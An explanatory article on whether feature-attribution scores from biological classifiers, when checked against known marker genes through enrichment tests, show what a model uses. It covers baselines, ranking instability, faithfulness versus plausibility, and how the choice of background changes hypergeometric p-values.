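# Testing feature-attribution explanations against known biology: enrichment tests and what a positive result shows

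## Attribution scores, known markers and the claims a match is said to support

Biologists train machine-learning models that use thousands of measurements to predict, for example, whether a tissue is cancerous, what type a cell is, or whether a protein will bind a stretch of DNA. Many of these models predict well, but nobody can tell by looking at one how it reaches its answer. To explain the predictions, researchers often use feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as a gene or a position in a DNA sequence, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. They then rank the features by score and look for known markers near the top. When a cancer classifier's highest-scoring genes include known cancer genes, researchers commonly conclude that the explanation is correct, and they sometimes draw broader conclusions.

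Many of these studies use gene expression data. Almost all cells in a body carry the same genes, but each cell type has only some of them switched on. The cell copies an active gene into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is its expression level. A microarray measures these levels with tens of thousands of short DNA probes on a chip. RNA sequencing reads the RNA molecules and counts how many came from each gene. Both methods produce a table with a row for each sample and a column for each gene or probe.

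A marker is a gene or other feature that biologists already accept as characteristic of a cell type, disease or process. *Deep Learning-Based Pan-Cancer Classification Model Reveals Tissue-of-Origin Specific Gene Expression Signatures* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which has raised expression in people with prostate cancer. A gene set is a named list of genes that share something, such as a pathway or a link to a disease. Public databases hold thousands of gene sets. COSMIC lists genes whose mutations contribute to cancer, with strong evidence of a causal role required for the first tier and weaker evidence for the second. DisGeNET collects associations between genes and diseases of all kinds, while KEGG and the Gene Ontology group genes by pathway and function. The reference set is whichever list a researcher compares a ranking with.

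### One study from data to conclusion

Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction based on gene expression*, went through the whole procedure. They used a public compilation of microarray data covering 54,675 probes in 27,887 tissue samples, 18,437 of them cancerous. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on four-fifths of the samples to tell cancer from non-cancer. It classified 95.7% of the remaining samples correctly.

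They then used the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation to score the inputs for every test sample that the network had classified as cancer, averaged the scores, and ranked the genes. They took lists of between 100 and 5,000 genes from the top of the ranking and tested whether each list contained more genes that DisGeNET links to cancer than expected by chance. The p-value, meaning the probability of an overlap at least that large in a random list, was around 0.05 at most lengths, though not at 300 or 500. They ran the same test on an alternative ranking, which scores a gene by the average weight of its outgoing connections in the network. Its p-value fell below 0.1 at only one length, 700.

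Hanczar and colleagues concluded that the network "mainly uses" genes with a known relation to cancer, and that relevance propagation gives a better interpretation than the weights do.

An enrichment test cannot support the word "mainly", because it only checks whether a list contains more labelled genes than chance predicts, and such a list can still consist mostly of unlabelled genes. Suppose 20% of all genes carry a cancer label and 25% of a 1,000-gene list do. The list then has 250 labelled genes where chance predicts about 200, which is a highly significant excess, but three-quarters of the list has no cancer label.

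The problem with the second conclusion is that a poor match can mean a bad explanation, a bad model or a discovery, and the p-value doesn't distinguish between them. When the weight-based ranking failed to match DisGeNET, Hanczar and colleagues counted the failure against the ranking method. But they also write that when an interpretation turns up genes with no connection to the disease, the network may have overfitted or learned a bias in the data. If the genes' relation to the disease is unknown, they propose the list as a source of new hypotheses.

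Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022) found a weaker match in *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*. They trained a network on 13,461 RNA-sequencing samples to separate tumours from normal tissue, reached 98.6% accuracy, and selected 1,768 protein-coding genes with high attribution scores. COSMIC's oncogenes (genes that drive cancer when overactive) tended to have positive scores and its tumour suppressors negative ones, but most of these genes scored low, many close to zero. The only enrichment found among the selected genes was small and confined to those with negative scores. Jha and colleagues concluded that the model relies largely on genes outside the established list, many of them involved in processing RNA. That may well be true, but the result would look the same if the attribution method had missed some of the cancer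 genes the network was using.

### How attribution methods produce a score

The methods compute different things, as a toy case shows. A classifier uses two genes that can substitute for each other, and its output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. In this sample both genes have the value 1, so the output is 1. If both were 0, the output would be 0.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. In the toy case both gradients are zero because the output is already at its maximum and a slight change to either gene doesn't affect it. Someone looking only at the gradients would conclude that neither gene matters, although together they account for the entire output.

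Integrated gradients repair this by collecting gradients along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, meant to carry no signal, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the score of feature i as

$$\mathrm{IntGrad}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

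where f is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of zero for both genes, the toy output climbs over the first half of the path and stays flat over the second, so each gene scores ½. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

A drawback of the method is that it needs a baseline. For an image, this can be a black picture, but gene expression has no obvious equivalent because no tissue has every gene switched off. Jha and colleagues, who used a variant of the method, took the median of their normal samples as the baseline. Hanczar and colleagues chose relevance propagation partly because it doesn't need one.

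Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model outputs under the name SHAP. The idea is to let the features join one at a time, in every possible order, and to average how much the output changes when feature i joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

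Here N is the set of all n features, S is a group of features that have already joined, and v(S) is the output with only that group present. In the toy case, whichever gene joins first takes the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each gene goes first in half the orders, so each scores ½. With thousands of genes, there are too many orders to compute, so software generally approximates the scores.

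*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the theorem behind SHAP, which is that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a feature at its baseline value must score zero, and a feature's score must not be lower in a model where it contributes at least as much to every group. The theorem holds for a fixed v and leaves the choice of v open. A network needs a number in every input slot, so the analyst has to decide whether to represent an absent gene with zero, the average, or a value from another patient. Different choices can give different scores.

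Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised for image classifiers, works backwards from the output. Each neuron j has a relevance R_j and splits it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to the signal each one sent:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}$$

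where z_ij is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and z_j is the total signal arriving at j. A neuron with relevance 2 that received signals of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The process repeats, layer by layer, until it reaches the genes. If z_j is close to zero the shares become enormous, so in practice a small constant goes into the denominator and the total no longer balances exactly. Because activations enter the calculation, a gene with heavy connections but almost no expression in a sample gets little relevance, which is the advantage Hanczar and colleagues saw over averaging the weights.

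The most direct approach is to alter the input and run the model again. With DNA, the analyst swaps each letter for the alternatives and records how the prediction changes, a procedure called in silico mutagenesis. With expression data, the analyst can set a gene to zero or to its average. In the toy case, when either gene is removed, the other keeps the output at 1, so both score zero.

The gradient and the single mutation therefore give both genes a score of zero, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give each gene a half. All four methods are calculated correctly, but they measure different properties of the same function, so "what the model uses" has to be defined before anyone can test whether a score measures it. The methods may differ less on real data. Hanczar and colleagues compared several gradient-type methods on their expression network and found that the results were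 correlated.

### Three claims that a match is used to support

Papers that report an overlap between top-ranked genes and known ones draw at least three different conclusions from it:

- Claim A: the attribution reports what the model uses.
- Claim B: the model uses established biology.
- Claim C: the feature causes the phenotype, that is, the disease or trait the model predicts.

Hanczar and colleagues use a match to support claim A when they prefer relevance propagation for its lower p-values, and to support claim B when they write that the network mainly uses known cancer genes. *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* also uses a match to support claim B. It describes a classifier that separates healthy donors from patients with any of several cancers. Of the 40 genes that integrated gradients ranked highest, 22 were already recorded as prognostic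 markers in the cancers under study and 7 more in other cancers. The paper presents this as support for the view that the model captures plausible biological signals. How strongly 29 out of 40 supports that view depends on how many of 40 randomly chosen genes would also be recorded as prognostic markers.

Papers tend to word Claim C more softly. *GAIN-BRCA*, which presents a graph-based classifier of breast cancer subtypes, states that features with high SHAP scores "may be involved in the cause and advancement of cancer" and gives this as the reason for its pathway analysis. The scores come from a random forest fitted to the training data, so they describe the forest and don't show whether the graph-based network relies on the same genes.

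Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) took a similarly indirect approach in *XA4C*. They trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on the genes of each of 334 pathways in six cancers. They then fitted a separate tree-based model to predict those numbers from the genes, computed SHAP values for that model, and named the top 1% "Critical genes". DisGeNET, which they treated as a gold standard, contained a larger share of the Critical genes than of the genes picked out by two conventional analyses. All three approaches had low success rates in COSMIC. Li and colleagues took the enrichment as evidence of the method's potential to "disclose massive unknown biology", and suggested that Critical genes take part in how the disease develops.

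The known genes act as a positive control. If a method recovers them, that is some reason to trust the unfamiliar genes it ranks alongside them. How strong a reason depends on which claim the control was testing.

When the evidence for claim B is a ranking, claim B depends on claim A, because a list of scores is not evidence about the model's habits unless the scores track them. Claim A can still hold where claim B fails. Jha and colleagues faced this risk because their two largest data sources were GTEx, which supplies normal tissue, and TCGA, which supplies mostly tumours, so a network could have learned to recognise the source instead of the disease. To reduce the risk, they added twelve smaller datasets and corrected for differences between sources. If the network had learned the source anyway, a perfectly accurate explanation would have listed genes that differ between laboratories,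 and the list would probably have made no sense to a cancer biologist.

Claim C is also separate. A prostate cancer classifier could rely heavily on PSA, and an attribution method could report this correctly, but PSA would still be a sign of the disease, which is enough for classification. Hanczar and colleagues note that a model finds correlations, not causes, and Jha and colleagues leave open whether their genes drive cancer, result from it, or both. A model may also not use a gene that causes the disease, because another gene carries the same information.

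### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, distinguish claim A from a match with prior knowledge. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses to reach its output. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe about the subject. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process language. They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. They complained that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness.

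Jacovi and Goldberg's clearest case is a system with an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each prediction, trained on justifications that people wrote. Its sentences will sound sensible because the training rewarded sounding like a person, but nothing requires them to describe the computation behind the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

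They also set out rules for testing faithfulness, two of which apply to biology. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. The second is that a test should not rely on human-provided "gold" answers, because a model can be wrong, or right for an odd reason, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Gold answers describe what the model ought to do, so using them makes the test more a test of plausibility. A list of marker genes is a gold answer of this kind. The same paper asks for faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and none will be faithful everywhere.

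Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation reflects the mechanisms of the underlying model, citing Jacovi and Goldberg. But they describe assessing it by comparing the explanation with "real data or expert knowledge". That comparison measures faithfulness only if the model has learned what the experts know, which is often in doubt. They also object to papers that report only the high-scoring biomarkers that were already known, and ask for figures covering the whole dataset. A complete comparison with prior knowledge is better than a selective one, but it depends on the same assumption about what the model has learned.

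### How common the practice is

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) made the broadest count, in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. They searched Web of Science for abstracts that combined terms for interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half checked its output by visual inspection, meaning someone looked at the highlighted genes or regions and judged whether they made sense. Most of the rest relied on indirect evidence, such as experimental maps of where proteins bind DNA, or on simplified synthetic data. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test what the explanation suggested. Most papers showed one to three successes and typically did not report whether other cases had failed.

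Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, extracted the information from the full texts of all 3,575 papers, guided by ten worked examples, and then checked its own answers in a second pass. One of the three researchers compared its output with a manual reading of 100 randomly chosen papers and found 98% agreement overall: 100% on the number of methods, 99% on whether a paper reported failures, 97% on the number of successes and 96% on the type of validation. Errors at that rate would barely change the 86% or the "nearly half". The 2.81% is less reliable, because the 4% error rate for validation type is larger than the figure. The search also included papers that only display attention weights in a protein model, so the percentages describe informal checks across a wide field and do not count formal enrichment tests. Zhou and colleagues also audited five methods on models of protein–DNA binding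 and found that the methods often contradicted one another. They regard the reliance on isolated successes as a threat to the field's credibility.

A narrower review, *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026), covers enrichment more directly. The reviewers searched the literature up to September 2026 for models that combine at least two kinds of molecular data to identify breast cancer subtypes. One reviewer extracted the details of each study and a second checked every entry against the full report. Of the 59 studies that trained a model to predict known labels, 22 applied an explicit attribution or feature-importance method after training, 25 included pathway enrichment or a similar plausibility analysis, and 2 examined some of the resulting biology in an outside data source. One study explicitly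 tested whether its explanations were stable, robust or true to the model. The reviewers counted only what a paper stated, so a few more may have run such tests without reporting them.

Pilodiya and colleagues warn against conflating these kinds of evidence. They say a ranked feature list describes the model, an enrichment test relates that list to annotated pathways, replication shows whether the relation holds elsewhere, and none of these proves a causal mechanism on its own. They are rightly cautious about claim C but accept claim A too easily, because a ranked list describes the model only if the attribution is faithful, and 58 of the 59 studies reported no test of faithfulness.

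## Turning attribution scores into a ranked list of genes

An attribution method scores every gene in every sample, so a study with 14,000 genes and 1,000 tumours produces 14 million scores. An enrichment test needs a single ranked list of genes, and each step in turning the scores into that list involves a choice that can change which genes rank highest.

### From a table of scores to one list

Methods such as integrated gradients first require a choice of baseline, which affects which genes score highly. In a linear model, a gene's score is its weight times the difference between its expression and the baseline. Suppose a gene has a weight of 2 and an expression of 8 in both a tumour and the average normal sample. It scores 16 with a baseline of zero, and 0 with the average normal sample as the baseline. A baseline of zero therefore favours genes that are highly expressed everywhere, while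 a normal-tissue baseline favours genes whose expression changes in cancer.

Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, compared four kinds of baseline on networks that identify a tissue from its gene expression. The baselines were all zeros, random values between 0 and 1, random profiles based on each gene's expression across all tissues, and similar profiles based on one tissue. All zeros gave the most reproducible scores for convolutional networks, which process the genes as if they were pixels in an image. The all-tissue profiles worked best for simpler, fully connected networks. The comparison measured reproducibility, so it doesn't show which baseline gives the most faithful scores.

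Integrated gradients also depend on how the model behaves between the baseline and the sample. This is awkward for genotypes, which count a person's copies of a genetic variant and can only be 0, 1 or 2. A straight line from 0 to 2 passes through values that nobody has. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) reports large and variable gradients in these regions, which suggests that the scores can depend heavily on inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Expression levels are continuous, but a profile halfway between normal tissue and a tumour may be just as unlike the training data.

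The next choice is whether to keep the sign. A positive score means the gene pushed the output towards the class, and a negative score means it pushed the output away. If a gene's scores are positive in some patients and negative in others, they cancel when averaged. Absolute values prevent this but lose the direction, which Jha and colleagues relied on when they compared oncogenes with tumour suppressors.

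The researcher then has to combine the samples. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning*, used the following formula for a model with C classes:

$$\phi_g^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\frac{|\phi_g(x_n)|}{\lVert \phi(x_n)\rVert}, \qquad \phi_g = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_g^{(c)}$$

Here φ_g(x_n) is the score of gene g in sample n, and N_c is the number of training samples of class c that the model classified correctly. The denominator is the length of the sample's score vector, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared gene scores. Dividing by it stops samples with large scores from dominating the average. The second formula averages over the classes, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

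An invented example with three genes and three patients shows how much these choices matter. The vector of scores has Euclidean length 7 for patient 1 and 3 for each of the other two.

| Gene | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Normalised absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.59 |

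The signed mean ranks the genes A, B, C. The absolute mean ranks them A, C, B, because gene C's negative score no longer cancels its positive ones. Normalising ranks them C, B, A, because gene A's lead came from one patient with large scores. All three methods are reasonable ways to summarise the same nine scores, but a two-gene list would leave out a different gene under each.

Averaging attribution scores over classes can also hide genes that matter for only one class. In an earlier study of 33 cancer types, *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023), taking the top genes of each class separately gave a more informative set than averaging over all samples.

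The final step is to choose a cut-off for the list, usually a round number. *Leveraging Multi-Model Machine Learning Algorithms for Tumor–Normal Classification and Discovery of Biomarkers* (2026) describes a typical recent procedure for colorectal cancer, which averages the absolute SHAP values over ten splits of the data, rescales them, combines them across five tree-based models and keeps the top 30 genes. The 2024 study by Bontonou and colleagues cut its lists at 100 genes. Any fixed cut-off keeps one gene and drops the next, even if their scores are almost equal.

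### How far different methods agree

Bontonou and colleagues asked whether explaining neural networks gives new insight into the biology of cancer. They assembled five public datasets and trained five kinds of model on 60% of the samples in each. One was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Two were versions of logistic regression, which gives each gene a weight. The L1 version sets many weights to zero, and the L2 version keeps them all but makes them small. The other two were a fully connected neural network and a graph network, which links genes whose expression is correlated. XGBoost gives the same result every time, but the other four depend on a random starting point, so the researchers trained each of those ten times.

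The table gives the balanced accuracy (the percentage classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes) on the remaining 40% of samples.

| Task | Samples | Genes | XGBoost | Logistic, L1 | Logistic, L2 | Fully connected | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 tumour types | 9,853 | 15,401 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| Breast tumour or surrounding healthy tissue | 1,210 | 13,946 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
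| Five breast cancer subtypes | 916 | 13,896 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Breast tumour or healthy breast | 1,384 | 14,373 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Any tumour or healthy tissue | 17,600 | 14,368 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

The neural networks were not clearly more accurate than logistic regression, which just takes a weighted sum across genes, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model's list of genes to another's.

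Bontonou and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the genes for the two networks and both logistic regressions. They compared these lists with rankings based on the logistic regression weights and on XGBoost's measure of how much each gene improves its trees. They also used five rankings that need no trained classifier. Three came from DESeq2 and EdgeR, standard programs that test each gene for differential expression, and from mutual information, which measures how much information a gene's expression gives about the class. The other two, based on variance and on principal component analysis, ignore the classes.

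The top 10 and top 100 genes often differed greatly between methods, especially between trained models and statistical tests. Logistic regression and the fully connected network tended to choose similar genes. When retrained, logistic regression kept more than 92% of its top 100 genes on every dataset, while the two neural networks varied more from run to run.

Even a single trained model could produce two different lists. Ranking the genes of a logistic regression by weight gave a distinct order from ranking them by integrated gradients, particularly in the L2 version. The mathematics explains why. In a two-class logistic regression, a gene's integrated-gradients score in a given sample is proportional to

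$$W_g\,(x_g - x'_g)$$

where W_g is the gene's weight, x_g its expression and x′_g its baseline value. A gene with a large weight scores little if its expression hardly departs from the baseline. Both rankings correctly describe the model, but a reference set could match one and miss the other.

### Why low-ranked genes can work as well

Bontonou and colleagues tested how many genes a trained model needs by masking genes, replacing their values with baseline values, from the bottom of the ranking up. When distinguishing breast tumours from healthy breast tissue, the L1 logistic regression needed only about 70 genes to maintain its predictions. The fully connected network needed about 1,400, the graph network 2,700 and the L2 regression 3,600. A list of the top 100 genes would leave out most of the genes the last three models need.

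They then masked genes from the top of the ranking. Masking all of the roughly 1,400 genes that had just proved sufficient did not make the fully connected network's predictions worse. These genes weren't necessary, because other genes carried the same information. By contrast, masking a small share of its top genes disrupted the L2 regression.

Masking tests which genes an existing model relies on, while retraining a model from scratch on a few genes shows what information those genes contain. On the healthy-versus-tumour breast task, every kind of model except the graph network reached its best performance with only its own 10 top-ranked genes, and the graph network needed 100. Classifying breast cancer subtypes took up to 500 genes.

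More surprisingly, repeating the experiment with the lowest-ranked genes showed that the bottom 100 were also enough to reach the best accuracy on the healthy-versus-tumour breast task. On the subtypes, the gap between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked genes was small. Randomly chosen genes fell in between.

This is because about 90% of all genes in the breast dataset differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, after correction for the number of tests. With 1,384 samples even a slight difference can be significant, so a gene that differs significantly isn't necessarily a good classifier alone, but a hundred weak signals can add up to a strong one. Some of the differences may also reflect where the samples came from, as in the data of Jha and colleagues. The same software processed all the samples, but the tumours are from TCGA and much of the healthy tissue is from GTEx.

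Bontonou and colleagues (2023) found the same redundancy across 33 cancer types. A logistic regression kept its prediction with 49 genes, but the team had to remove the top 817 before the prediction suffered. Almost any random set of 800 genes classified the tumours well, even when the team excluded the most important genes.

Redundancy also distorts the ranking. Suppose ten interchangeable genes in a pathway together account for half of a model's output, and an unrelated gene accounts for a tenth. If the attribution is divided equally among the ten, each scores 0.05 and the unrelated gene outranks them all, although the pathway contributes five times as much. A model may instead rely on only one of the ten, which puts that gene at the top and the other nine near the bottom.

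Bontonou and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 33 classes, each with about 370 genes made overactive and grouped into pathways. When the classes shared no overactive pathways, 72% of the 370 top-ranked genes in a sample were among those made overactive. When pathways could overlap, 43% were. Spreading each gene's score over the genes correlated with it raised these figures to 100% and 96%. The simulation made genes in the same pathway strongly correlated, and real pathways are less tidy, so the gain would probably be smaller on real data. A classifier can also reach 99.5% accuracy, as this one did, without using every gene that separates the classes, so the lower figures don't prove that the original scores were unfaithful.

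If many sets of genes classify equally well, a model may not rely on the genes that differ most between classes. In the 2024 study, Bontonou and colleagues retrained the fully connected network on selected genes. It performed better with genes chosen by DESeq2 or mutual information than with those chosen by its own attributions. They suggest this is because the network reaches near-perfect accuracy early in training, without having to identify the most strongly differing genes.

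### Different genes, different pathways

Bontonou and colleagues tested a common defence of unstable gene lists, that different genes may point to the same biological process, and found that the enriched gene sets often differed from method to method. They compared each method's top 100 genes with a large collection of gene sets and recorded the ten most enriched. Sets related to cancer appeared for several methods, so a researcher who had tried only one of them could have reported a successful match. DESeq2 and EdgeR agreed reasonably well with each other, as did logistic regression and the fully connected network. Across the 33 tumour types, there was very little overlap.

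XGBoost gave the opposite result on the healthy-versus-tumour breast task. It reached 98.3% accuracy using only 22 genes, and those genes showed no enrichment. An enrichment test has little power on a list that short, and the model's accuracy didn't depend on its genes belonging to a named set.

The graph network was the most puzzling case. It distinguished tumours of any type from healthy tissue with 99.4% accuracy, but its top 100 genes differed between the two classes about as much as randomly chosen genes did. Bontonou and colleagues say this casts serious doubt on the interpretation of its scores. The attributions may be unfaithful, or the network may in fact use these genes. The network also pools information from correlated genes, so a gene could score highly because of its position in the graph. Comparing the genes' differences between classes can't show which explanation is right.

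Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, found that pathway results could be unstable even within one family of models. They trained networks on proteins, lipids and small molecules from lung cells to detect influenza infection. Every network classified the held-out samples perfectly, yet molecules that SHAP ranked among the most important in one run sometimes fell below the median in another. The top ten Gene Ontology terms from the enrichment tests also tended to differ between runs. With only 60 samples and more than 2,000 features, this dataset was unusually prone to instability. Still, the study shows that researchers can't assume interchangeable genes will lead to the same pathway.

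### The effect of preparing the data differently

Some of the choices come before training. Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, studied classifiers that use gut bacteria to distinguish healthy people from those with a disease or condition. They applied eight transformations to more than 8,500 samples from 24 datasets. One recorded only whether each microbe was present, and the other seven used its abundance, for instance as a share of the total or as a logarithm. They trained three kinds of model on each version of the data and ranked the microbes by mean absolute SHAP value.

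With random forests, which combine many decision trees, presence or absence alone predicted about as well as abundance, but the two versions shared only around half of their top 25 microbes. Some other pairs of transformations gave almost identical lists. This agreement is weaker evidence of a reliable ranking than it seems, because a decision tree splits samples at a threshold and so uses only the order of the values, which taking a logarithm doesn't change. Elastic net, a form of logistic regression, depends on the scale of the values, and its lists varied more.

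Which well-known bacteria scored higher also depended on the kind of data. Abundance data raised the scores of common gut species such as *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, while presence–absence data raised those of *Akkermansia muciniphila*, a candidate probiotic, and *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, which can cause disease. A researcher could find familiar names on either list and take them as confirmation.

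### What one list from one model can support

A gene list from one trained model is only one of the lists that retraining could produce, and how much those lists differ depends on the model and the data. In an experiment on interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured how much each gene's rank varied between training runs, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. For standard integrated gradients, the typical spread was between about 0.05 and 0.13, well below the 0.278 expected if the rankings were unrelated. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but in a list of 14,000 genes a spread of 0.1 is 1,400 places. Unless the highest-ranked genes move much less than the typical gene, many will drop in and out of the top 100.

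More careful training can't remove the problem when genes are interchangeable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (putting every pair of features in order). If two genes carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on gene A, and another run an equally good model that relies more on gene B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't call it a tie. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

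One proposed remedy for unstable gene rankings is to average the scores of at least 25 models and report ties where the order remains uncertain. Averaging worked well for the fully connected networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to recognise 82 normal and cancerous tissues. Individual networks shared few of their top 100 genes, partly because the team left a source of randomness switched on while computing the scores. After averaging, most attribution methods gave lists that overlapped by more than 90%.

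But a stable list can still be wrong. Averaging also made the convolutional networks' lists more reproducible, yet the resulting genes didn't overlap with those from single convolutional networks or from the fully connected ones, and they weren't enriched for any biological function. An average also describes a group of models. That is an improvement if the aim is to learn which genes are useful for recognising a disease, but the average may not explain the particular model that a hospital uses.

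Researchers can at least show how stable their gene list is. *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum* (2026) reports how often each gene was selected over 50 refits of the model. Five of the 13 genes were selected every time, while four were selected in 60% of the refits or fewer. *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin* (2026) reports that none of its 201 signature genes appeared among the top 100 SHAP genes of any of three other models trained on the same data, which the original list alone would not have shown.

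A researcher who chooses a gene list after seeing which ones match known biology can find a match by chance. Three baselines, signed or absolute scores, normalised or raw scores, and four cut-offs make 48 possible lists from a single trained model. If each list has a 5% chance of passing the enrichment test when there is no real enrichment, 2.4 of the 48 will pass on average. Researchers therefore need to fix these choices before the test or report the results for all the lists.

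## Measuring the overlap and choosing the background

After fixing a top-ranked list, the researcher counts the known markers in it and calculates how often a random list of the same size would contain at least as many. Biologists call this over-representation analysis and usually do it with the hypergeometric test, also known as Fisher's exact test. The result depends heavily on which genes the random list is drawn from.

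### The hypergeometric test

Suppose a hypothetical cancer classifier uses the expression levels of N = 12,000 genes, of which K = 120 are known markers. An attribution method ranks the genes, and the top n = 100 include 6 markers.

If the ranking had nothing to do with the markers, every possible list of 100 genes would be equally likely. (Correlated genes break this assumption.) A list with exactly j markers combines j of the 120 markers with 100 − j of the other 11,880 genes, so the probability of such a list is

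$$P(X=j)=\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

where the brackets stand for the number of ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper. The average overlap is nK/N = 1. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over the observed overlap and every larger one.

| Markers in a random list of 100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% |
| 1 | 37.1% |
| 2 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
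| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.28% |
| 6 or more | 0.049% |

Six markers therefore give p = 0.000489. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020), in *Gene Set Analysis*, lay out the same test as a two-by-two table, which here would have 6 markers and 94 other genes in the list, and 114 markers and 11,786 other genes outside it. They also describe the binomial distribution as an approximation for large backgrounds, which here gives 0.00053.

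The test has little power on short lists. In this example, three markers give p = 0.08 and four give 0.018, so an overlap must be at least four times the chance level to be significant at 0.05. If markers were truly enriched threefold, the test would detect it only about a third of the time. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) found that lists of 700 to 900 genes, or 5% to 9% of those detected, worked best in a study of differential expression. Attribution studies often use lists of only 30 or 100 genes, so a failure to find enrichment is only weak evidence against the ranking.

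### Which genes belong in the background

The background should contain every gene that could have entered the top-ranked list. For an attribution ranking, that means at most the genes the model received as inputs. Changing the background changes the result, even though the list and its six markers stay the same:

| Background | Genes | Markers | Listed genes | Overlap | Expected | Observed ÷ expected | p |
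|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All protein-coding genes | 20,000 | 120 | 100 | 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| Detected genes | 12,000 | 120 | 100 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.00049 |
| Most variable genes | 2,000 | 60 | 90 | 6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.0497 |

The first row adds 8,000 genes that the experiment didn't detect, none of them markers. Including them is a mistake because they weren't in the model's input and so could not have entered the list. The mistake makes the p-value about 16 times smaller.

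The third row includes only the 2,000 genes whose expression varies most between samples. These include 60 of the markers, 90 of the 100 listed genes and all 6 overlaps. The p-value rises a hundredfold, to 0.0497, and would be 0.13 with five overlaps instead of six. Markers make up 3% of the variable genes but only 0.6% of the rest, so any ranking that favours variable genes will include extra markers. Attribution methods tend to rank variable genes highly, because a gene that hardly departs from its baseline can't contribute much to the output.

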